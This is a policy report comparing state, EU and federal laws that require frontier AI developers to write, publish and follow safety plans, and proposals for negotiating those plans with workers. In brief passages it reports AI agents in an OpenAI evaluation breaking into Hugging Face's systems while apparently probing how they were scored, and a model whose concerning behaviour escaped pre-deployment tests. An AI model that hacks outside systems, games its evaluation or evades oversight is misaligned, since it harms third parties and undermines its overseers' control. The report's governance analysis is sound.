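# Mandatory internal safety plans and worker involvement at AI developers

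## Internal safety plans and the forms of worker involvement

An internal safety plan is a company's written account of the risks it creates, the measures it will take against them and who is responsible for those measures. American factories that handle dangerous chemicals have had to write such plans since the 1990s. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing their own in 2023, at first voluntarily. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, and eight set conditions under which they would halt development. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan,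 which the statute calls a framework.

A more demanding proposal would have developers negotiate the plan with representatives chosen by employees or their union. The plan would be binding, open to outside audit and publicly filed, and developers would face consequences for breaking it. The proposal combines ideas from hazardous-industry law and employment law.

### Regulation by required planning

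A regulator can require a company to take a specific measure, such as installing a particular piece of safety equipment. It can require a result, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit, and let the company choose the method. Or it can require the company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gave this third approach its name and explained when a government should prefer it.

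Regulators can require specific equipment, which works well when companies are similar and their technology changes slowly, or specific results, which works well when the regulator can measure them cheaply. Neither condition holds for meat plants. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set its own limit at each point, monitor it and correct any lapse. Chemical safety is similarly hard to measure. No laboratory test shows that a site handles its chemicals safely, and even an unsafe site can go years without an accident.

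The case for treating AI the same way depends on what developers and regulators each know. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explicitly assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more specific rules. Lawmakers seem to have acted on similar assumptions. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, observe that AI regulation in the West, mandatory or voluntary, has so far been almost entirely of the planning kind.

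A company may know its risks best and still have no reason to spend money on them. Coglianese and Lazer built a small model of this problem. Planning costs the company *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff *M*, which may be negative and which it learns only by planning. Left alone, the company plans if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

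A duty to plan is enough when the study looks too expensive but would pay for itself once done. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which makes companies plan but does not make them follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If acting on the plan would lose money, the expected penalty for not acting has to be larger than the loss. But if the regulator penalises only the failure to act, a company can skip the study or hide its expensive findings. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is also the hardest one, in which the company gains from neither planning nor acting and the regulator has to enforce both. Holding a new AI model back from a developer's own staff is plausibly such a case, because the delay hurts the developer while much of the benefit goes to people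 outside the company.

### One clause and five features

Suppose a developer's plan contains this invented clause:

> Before employees use a new model in tools that can run code on company systems, a test team will examine it for 72 hours. The head of safety will then decide in writing whether wider use may begin.

The clause concerns internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task, so a publicly sold model still counts when it helps to train its successor. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product and more access,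 including the ability to change code or launch training runs. Customers and outside researchers see none of this. The law is also less settled for internal use than for public releases. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats how far the EU's main AI statute covers internal use as an open question.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done something similar to what the clause describes. It reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had held the model back from internal coding tools for 24 hours. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, and research leaders reviewed the combined recommendation before lifting the block. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when employees used the model under monitoring.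 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after failures that its existing tests had not captured.

A law can include any one of the five features without the others. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner must certify each toxics plan, but the company does not have to follow it and the public cannot read it. California makes a developer's plan binding and public, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in the statute. It therefore helps to add the features to the clause one at a time.

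As it stands, the clause is a statement of intent. Anthropic's check had a similar status, since the company introduced it voluntarily and said it would repeat it for future models. In a **binding** plan, the 72 hours become a legal duty, and a manager who opens access after 30 hours puts the company in breach. But if the developer may amend the plan at will, it can cut the 72 hours to 24 and still comply.

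If the plan is **negotiated**, management no longer sets the length of the testing window alone. In a later review, Anthropic found that its short window had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and that limiting access to a small group had reduced the variety of settings in which they saw the model work. Worker representatives who had heard this from the testers might ask for a longer window, for access to widen in stages, or for a guarantee that nobody will punish a tester for recommending delay. They might also ask for a shorter window, because many of their colleagues will want the new tool.

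When the plan is **audited**, an outside body checks whether the team tested for 72 hours and whether such a test could have found anything important. Access logs can show whether the test ran its full length, but judging the test's quality takes expertise and time. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Drawing on other industries, Coglianese and Lazer caution that auditors chosen and paid by the company have some incentive to be lenient.

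Once the plan is **publicly filed**, anyone can compare the developer's conduct with its stated rule, and competitors' staff can ask why their own employer tests for less time. A document can also be filed with an agency without being published. Under SB 53, developers publish the plan but send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Those summaries are exempt from the public-records law, according to the bill's digest as reproduced by CalMatters. Some secrecy is defensible because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, details of safeguards could help adversaries or a misaligned model evade them. They suggest high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators and trusted third parties. For the invented clause, that could mean publishing the 72 hours and the name of the office that decides, while keeping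 the list of tests confidential.

A plan is **enforced** when somebody can discover a breach and act on it. That could be a regulator with the power to fine the company or order the model offline. Under a negotiated plan, it could also be an arbitrator who hears complaints from workers' representatives. Breaches involving internal use are hard to discover because regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally. The size of the penalty also matters. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If a three-day delay costs a developer more than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, the fine alone gives it no reason to wait, though it may still care about its reputation.

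### How much say workers have

"Worker involvement" can mean anything from notifying workers to giving them a veto. The table lists four degrees of involvement, from weakest to strongest, and applies each to the invented clause.

| Degree | What the employer must do | What happens to the 72-hour clause |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers' representatives what it has decided or intends to do | They receive the clause and perhaps the test results |
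| Consultation | Hear them before deciding, though it may decide against them | They argue for a week of testing; management listens and may keep 72 hours |
| Negotiation | Seek agreement with them in good faith | The two sides bargain over the length; if they fail to agree, the law says what follows |
| Co-decision | Obtain their consent or an arbitrator's ruling | The clause has no effect until they agree or the arbitrator rules |

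Existing safety rules already require some forms of worker involvement. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires chemical companies to inform employees by making written operating procedures available to those who work with the process.

Negotiation is the hardest degree to place, because its strength depends on what happens when the two sides deadlock. If the employer may then impose its final offer, the representatives' only influence comes from their ability to strike, resign or embarrass the company. If an arbitrator decides, negotiation comes close to co-decision. Representatives with a right of consent can block weak clauses, but they can also block strict ones, such as a rule that the company log everything its employees do with the model.

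A union or a works council may represent workers. All the employees of a workplace elect the works council, which has legal rights to be informed and consulted, and sometimes to decide jointly with management. A safety committee brings managers and workers' representatives together to review hazards, and may only be able to give advice.

An individual's right to report a danger differs from all four degrees of worker involvement. Suppose an engineer notices colleagues using the new model 30 hours into the 72-hour test. Whistleblower protection shields her from retaliation if she reports this through a channel the law covers, but it gives her no say in how long the test should be. Workers' representatives who helped set that length may never hear of the breach unless someone like her reports it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers but gives workers' representatives no role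 in drafting the plan.

### Whose safety and whose voice

Labour law balances power between an employer and its employees, while safety regulation protects anyone who may be hurt, whether or not they work for the company.

An explosion at a chemical plant can kill both workers and people living nearby. In the United States, OSHA's 1992 rule protects the workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency's 1996 rule protects the surrounding public. The requirements are so similar that the agencies arranged for companies to satisfy both with a single management system, as Coglianese and Lazer recount. Frontier developers plan mostly for other dangers, and the threats METR found most often in their plans were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A developer's employees are no more exposed to a pandemic or a failed power grid than other people are. Representatives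 who bargain over the 72 hours would therefore be speaking largely for people outside the company, and whether labour law lets them do so is a separate question.

It also matters which workers are represented. Researchers design and test the models. Engineers build the systems that run the models, and are likely to notice when someone bypasses a restriction. Managers set deadlines and approve releases, so many of them would represent the employer in a negotiation. Contractors may do the same work as employees without the same legal standing. Data workers write, label and rate the examples from which models learn, often for an outside supplier. They may see troubling output early but know nothing about how the developer uses the model internally.

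A vote limited to direct employees would leave out most data workers and contractors. California's legislators similarly removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections when they amended the bill. A vote open to everyone could elect representatives who have a strong mandate on pay and hours but have never worked with an unreleased model.

Security measures could widen that gap. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers restrict their most advanced internal systems to staff who need them, possibly with security clearance. This is sensible protection against theft and misuse, but a representative without access would be bargaining over tests they cannot inspect. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, roughly how many employees can use such models and how senior they are. Employees could use the same figures to check whether any of their representatives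 have worked with the model at issue.

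## The case for plans that developers write and outsiders check

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The European Union has a comparable scheme, and a bill in the US Congress would apply the approach nationally. None of them specifies how many hours a developer must test a new model before its staff may use it. The developer decides that in its plan, which it is then legally required to follow.

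### Why legislators leave the drafting to developers

The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contain most of the argument. Major developers already published safety plans as an industry custom, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore required large frontier developers to publish such plans. It also wanted to draw on the industry's expertise and to spare smaller companies the requirement.

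Developers know their own models better than lawmakers do, and the methods change quickly. California's legislators doubted that their definitions would last, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still cover the right models and companies. If a definition based on computing power needs a yearly review, a statutory list of tests would probably become outdated sooner.

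If a statute had fixed the testing window at the 24 hours that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, that window would have remained legally sufficient even after the company found the window's flaws, until the legislature changed the law. A developer that controls its own plan can lengthen the window the same week.

Voluntary plans had that flexibility too, but under the statute, California's Attorney General can now seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own plan. The Attorney General can also seek one for a materially false or misleading statement about following the plan, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Because the three state laws list the same ten topics, researchers can compare rival companies' published plans.

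The design also has a political advantage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, believes both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing. New York's experience also suggests this advantage. Governor Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer can now write much the same plan for all three states. Support from both companies and their critics is only weak evidence that a rule works, but a stricter rule might not have passed.

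### Five schemes compared

Much of the language in the New York, Illinois and federal texts comes from California's, often word for word. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Illinois text is the engrossed version, which predates the governor's signature, and the federal text is the bill as introduced in July.

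This account of Europe relies mainly on METR's comparison of the enacted laws. The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European penalty comes from Article 101 of the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) |
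|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs a plan** | Developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Developers that use more than 10^25 operations and offer the model in the EU; the EU's AI Office can exempt or add models | Same computing threshold as California; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
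| **What it must contain** | Ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, incidents and internal use | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | How the developer assesses and reduces risk, decides whether risk is acceptable and assigns responsibility | Nine similar topics, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| **Who may change it** | The developer, which must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | The developer, which updates it as appropriate | The developer, within the federal minimum; reasons public within 30 days |
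| **What is public or filed** | Plan and model reports public; summaries of internal-use risk go to the state in confidence | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts filed with the state | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report in public | Plan and model reports go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Plan, model reports and redacted audit report public; internal-use summaries go to the Commerce Department in confidence |
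| **Who audits** | No audit duty | No audit duty | An independent third party, yearly, on compliance | Outside evaluators test new models, with an exception for those similar to or safer than earlier ones | A third party, yearly, on compliance; for the very largest, also a licensed verifier on adequacy |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
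| **Status, December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | In committee, under revision |
| **Role for staff** | Protected reporting | No section on employees | Protected reporting | Protected reporting; companies commit to allow open challenge of risk decisions | Auditors may have access to personnel |

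The state penalties are small relative to the companies they target. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which California's plan requirement begins, and a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act falls in between. It counts each day as a separate violation, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. It would also let the US Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

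The revenue tests leave a gap for companies that spend heavily but sell little. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a plan. The federal bill would cover many such companies by counting what they spend on AI, but it still requires $50 million in revenue over three years. A well-funded company that kept its best model for its own research could be exempt from both plan requirements.

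None of the five schemes gives workers' representatives a part in writing or amending the plan. SB 53 does reserve three of fourteen seats for labour organisations, but on a separate body, a consortium to design a public computing cluster, if the state funds it. New York's act provides even less for staff. METR's summary describes the act's duties as the same as California's apart from detail and reporting speed, but the list of the act's sections includes none on employees.

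The June 2026 draft that preceded the federal bill barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors' outline of the later bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no such section. The bill does give auditors access to a developer's "personnel" as well as its records, so an engineer who saw colleagues bypass a restriction could tell an auditor if the auditor asked her.

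### What the outside check covers

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. On METR's reading of the act, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its plan and issued the required reports. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

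Such an auditor could hold a developer to the invented 72-hour clause. But almost any test would satisfy a plan that promised only "appropriate testing before wide internal use". Because the penalty is for breaking the plan, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. New York tries to counter this by requiring plans to describe the ten topics in detail, and its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. It is not yet clear how much detail the department will require.

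To keep auditors independent, the Illinois act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking and copying. The weak point is that the developer redacts the report before publishing it, and under the engrossed text the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency also get only the redacted version. They have to trust the company's view of what counts as a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

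The federal bill would also have outsiders check more than compliance at the largest developers. Developers in its "large" tier would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own plan. Those in the "very large" tier, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the audit certifies that a company keeps to its chosen plan, while the verification organisation vets whether the company's safety practices are adequate.

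The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model has probability *p* of bringing benefits *B* and probability *q* of causing a disaster with harm *H*, a natural reading is that its safeguards are adequate when *pB* is greater than *qH*.

That test is permissive because it compares total benefits with total expected harm and ignores what one more precaution would achieve. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, since its expected harm is $10 billion. A $50 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would cut the expected harm by $5 billion. The developer ought to adopt it, but the model passes without it. The test also weighs benefits to customers and shareholders against harm to people who may be neither,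 and nobody has a reliable way to estimate *q*. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the assessments, which could tighten the test, but the definition would stay in the statute.

The incentives for verifiers look better. A verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously. It could lose its licence if a model that it had verified turned out to fall short. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. A verifier that wants to stay in business therefore has reason to write problems down, which may offset some of the pressure to please the client. (Experience with auditors in other industries comes later.)

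If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, which could be renewed if there were a new finding. No American state has the power to suspend a model under its frontier AI law.

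It is uncertain whether any of it will become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, argued that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill's co-author, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it by November, after her party had won both chambers in the midterm elections. According to Politico's reporting, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), her version would displace only weaker state laws and would add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress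 ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

All of these schemes need competent auditors. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills meant to supply them, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

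Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards whenever they carried out an audit under a state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). By July 2025 the bill also let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency estimated the cost at $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A registry regulates auditors but does not by itself require anyone to hire one.

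Some developers have offered more access than the law requires. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch the 72-hour test as it happened, while an annual auditor would reconstruct it from logs months later.

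On 29 September both companies and four others signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The value of an embedded evaluator depends on terms that a pledge does not settle, such as who selects and pays the evaluator, which systems the evaluator may access and whether the company can stop publication.

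### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the incident report it published in August.

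The subject was one that a California plan has to cover. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Its duty to report incidents is much narrower. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. They must also report other harm if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

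A break-in that injured nobody could otherwise qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to defeat controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test is such an evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, drops the injury requirement and counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. It gives developers 72 hours to report, as Illinois and New York will, while California allows 15 days. Illinois and New York keep California's narrower definition, however. A shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that cannot see what its agents are doing can report long after an incident and still comply.

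Under Europe's code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the report must include the root cause and the chain of events. But it is unclear how far the AI Act covers models in internal use.

OpenAI gave outside investigators more access than the law required. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports in August alongside OpenAI's. METR described messages between the agents and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them. It could hardly have learned this without seeing the company's internal records. No American frontier AI law then in force gave outside investigators a right to see those records. California does not require audits, and Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028. If OpenAI had refused access, outsiders would have had only the victim's account and whatever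 OpenAI chose to publish.

### The author can rewrite the plan

Axios reported in August that, after the incident, OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. Supporters of company-written plans want to protect this freedom to change procedures within weeks of learning something alarming, but it also lets developers weaken their plans.

Under California's law, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its plan has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or require the developer to publish before making the change. So a developer could cut the 72-hour test to 24 hours on Monday, open the model to all its engineers on Tuesday and tell the public a month later. New York and Illinois copied the rule. An Illinois auditor the following year might well find substantial compliance, because the company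 had followed the plan in force at the time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53. It dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

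Anthropic gave competition as its reason for removing the promise to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument and may be right, since a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month. But a pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic removed its pledge because competition could make it hard to keep.

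Publication worked in one respect, because reporters could compare the old policy with the new one and Anthropic had to defend the change in public. But Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone, and SB 53 would not have stopped it from making the same change to a plan that the statute required, as long as it published the new text and its reasons on time.

Anthropic's reasoning supports a common minimum, since a developer loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. The state laws don't set one, because they bind each company only to its own promises, which it can weaken when a competitor weakens its own. The federal bill comes closer, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every plan and a verifier could object that a weaker version was inadequate. New York's regulator may be able to do something similar through its rules.

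In the meantime, legislators could also let a developer strengthen its plan immediately but require it to publish any weaker version 30 days before that version takes effect. This would give employees, regulators and rivals time to object. The developer could still adopt the weaker plan over their objections, because none of the five schemes requires anyone else's consent.

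## The case for plans negotiated with workers' representatives

Under a negotiated plan, management would have to agree the text with representatives chosen by the staff, and would need their consent again before cutting the 72-hour test.

The main supporters of a formal role for AI workers are Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on the democratic governance of AI. They want workers to share in a company's important decisions. None of them writes about safety plans in particular, but adopting such a plan would be one of those decisions.

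### What the supporters argue

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that AI is hard to regulate from outside because it changes quickly and people inside the companies learn about the changes long before regulators do. A regulator that acts early may stifle useful work, while one that waits gives companies great freedom in the meantime. Cars were easier to regulate, in her view, because they are a settled product with a known use. AI developers keep revising both what they build and what it is for, so she wants safety checks to operate inside the company, where people make those decisions.

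Ferreras proposes a second chamber alongside the board. Shareholders would choose one chamber and workers the other, the two would jointly elect top management, and the workers' chamber could veto the main strategic decisions. This goes further than German codetermination, in which workers at large companies elect half the supervisory board but shareholders choose the chair, who has the deciding vote. Ferreras also thinks whistleblower protection is too weak, because companies can offset it with generous departure packages and non-disclosure agreements.

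In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (2026), Andrias argues that the people closest to AI can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public do. She adds that they have leverage because engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and hard to replace. American law makes it difficult to turn that leverage into an agreement. Employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, and the penalties for refusing to bargain in good faith are, in her words, "nearly nonexistent". Only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services are unionised.

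The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* makes a milder proposal. OpenAI has a non-profit parent, and a trust selects part of Anthropic's board. The group thinks these unusual structures could accommodate worker-run committees with more say over decisions that managers usually make. It wants the members to range from elite engineers to quality-assurance and support staff.

### Knowledge, consent and rights

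These arguments combine three independent claims: that workers know more, that a second signatory makes promises harder to drop, and that people affected by a decision have a right to a say in it.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview gives some support to the claim about knowledge, because the model's most concerning behaviour appeared only once employees used it. This is a good reason to ask staff what they have seen, but a weaker reason to give them a veto, since a manager can listen to an engineer and then decide. Ferreras would reply that managers who answer only to shareholders have little reason to act on bad news. Even so, the engineer who noticed the fault may never stand for election as a representative, so representatives add most when colleagues tell them things they would not tell a manager.

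One argument for a second signatory is that it could stop a developer from weakening its plan. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of gaps in AI governance, finds that no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment, and that when one developer weakens its standards, others face pressure to follow. The study assessed voluntary policies, but even the new state laws let a developer rewrite its plan, and only someone whose consent it needs could prevent that. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests protecting a company's mission in a similar way, by giving an outside organisation a "golden share" that would let it stop specific kinds of violation.

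Requiring workers' representatives to approve a safety plan helps only if they sometimes disagree with management. If Anthropic had needed its workers' consent to drop its pledge to pause, their representatives might have refused. They might also have accepted the company's argument about competitors, especially if they owned company shares. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees "cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest" when a few of them stand to make a great deal of money. At the least, management would have had to persuade people who understood the technical details before making the change.

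Ferreras compares a company that answers only to shareholders to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords with no House of Commons. On this view, workers should have a vote even if it does not improve the plan, so evidence about accidents cannot refute this claim about rights.

But if being affected by a decision gives people a right to share in it, those who could die in a pandemic have at least as strong a claim as the engineers. The Collective Intelligence Project would give the public a separate voice through a council of experts and ordinary citizens, which might hold a seat on the company's board. Staff also have a narrower right of their own, because they have an interest in the conditions under which the company asks them to build or test dangerous systems.

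Someone who accepts only the claim about knowledge should be content with consultation, but the claim about the second signatory justifies at least negotiation, with a deadlock rule that stops management from getting its way by waiting.

### Proposals that have some of the parts

No published bill or paper appears to combine worker negotiation, outside audits and public filing for AI developers. The closest is Alexander Oldham's ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), which he submitted to California's Attorney General in December 2025 and amended in January. It would require frontier developers to maintain a "Protection Plan" that is public except for trade secrets. A state commission would judge the plans with help from independent evaluators it has certified.

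The initiative's penalties are far larger than SB 53's. A material violation of the plan could cost up to 15% of the company's revenue from California during the violation. A company earning $10 billion a year there could pay about $125 million for a month-long breach. Employees could also sue to stop a continuing violation after giving the company 30 days to correct it, but they would have no part in writing the plan. The initiative mentions labour organisations only as one source of advice when the commission decides which systems are powerful enough to regulate.

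Other proposals call for negotiation, but between different parties. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) wants employers to reach agreements with their workers before introducing AI. These agreements would cover job security, retraining and data collection at companies that use AI. ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* proposes that employers without an agreement lose access to government contracts and research incentives. iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs* reports that the unions also want a new regulator to back the agreements. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) does address developers, but it proposes that they bargain with the people who produce the information that AI systems use.

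Competition between developers is a problem for any agreement that covers only one company. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, proposes industry-wide bargaining over how employers adopt AI. He cites California's Fast Food Council, where worker and employer representatives set binding standards for pay, conditions and safety. A similar council could set a minimum testing period for all frontier developers, so that no company lost ground to its rivals by testing for longer.

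### One design, step by step

Suppose a statute combined these parts and applied them to a developer with 4,000 employees whose current plan contains the 72-hour clause. The numbers that follow are invented, and the example does not address whether American labour law would allow such a body.

The staff first elect nine representatives. Researchers, engineers and security staff choose five, other employees choose two, and contractors who have worked on the company's models for at least six months choose two. The reserved seats make it likely that some representatives have worked with unreleased models. Executives who approve releases may neither vote nor stand. If the staff have a recognised union, it fills the seats. The company may not choose the people it bargains with. According to the law firm Garrigues, Spain's Supreme Court applied the same principle when it annulled an equality plan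 that an employer had negotiated with five workers it had chosen itself.

The representatives then receive the draft plan, the latest audit, internal test results, the incident record and the schedule for new models. They also see the company's full assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which California's Office of Emergency Services receives only in summary. They read the most sensitive documents in a secure room and sign a confidentiality agreement that lets them speak to the auditor and the regulator. The company withholds the model's weights and instructions for making a pathogen, because the representatives do not need them to judge how long a test should last. At least three of the nine representatives have the same access to new models as the test team.

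The workers' representatives may hire two technical advisers and a lawyer, and the company pays for them up to a fixed budget. The advisers come from a list of people the state has certified for expertise, independence and confidentiality, much as Oldham's commission would certify evaluators. An adviser who helped negotiate the plan may not audit it later.

The talks cover how long tests last, who runs them, how quickly access widens afterwards, which findings would stop wider use, and how to protect testers who recommend delay. Neither side may bargain below the legal minimum. Pay belongs in separate talks, so that nobody can trade testing time for a bonus. Management still decides which models to train and what to sell, so workers get much less power than Ferreras wants.

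The two sides have 90 days to agree a first plan and 21 days to agree an amendment, with a mediator joining for the final week. They negotiate standing rules for all models because holding three months of talks for each new model would be impractical.

The chief executive signs the plan for the company, and the chair of the representatives signs if six of the nine approve. The chair's signature records the representatives' consent to the text. The company alone remains responsible for following the plan and for any harm that results, because few employees would stand for election if signing made them liable for an accident.

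The company files the complete plan with the regulator and publishes a version that omits the test questions and the details of security systems. The published version includes any objections from representatives who voted against the plan. If the company and the representatives disagree about a redaction, the regulator decides. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the company followed the plan and whether the tests were adequate, and sends the full report to the company, the representatives and the regulator at the same time.

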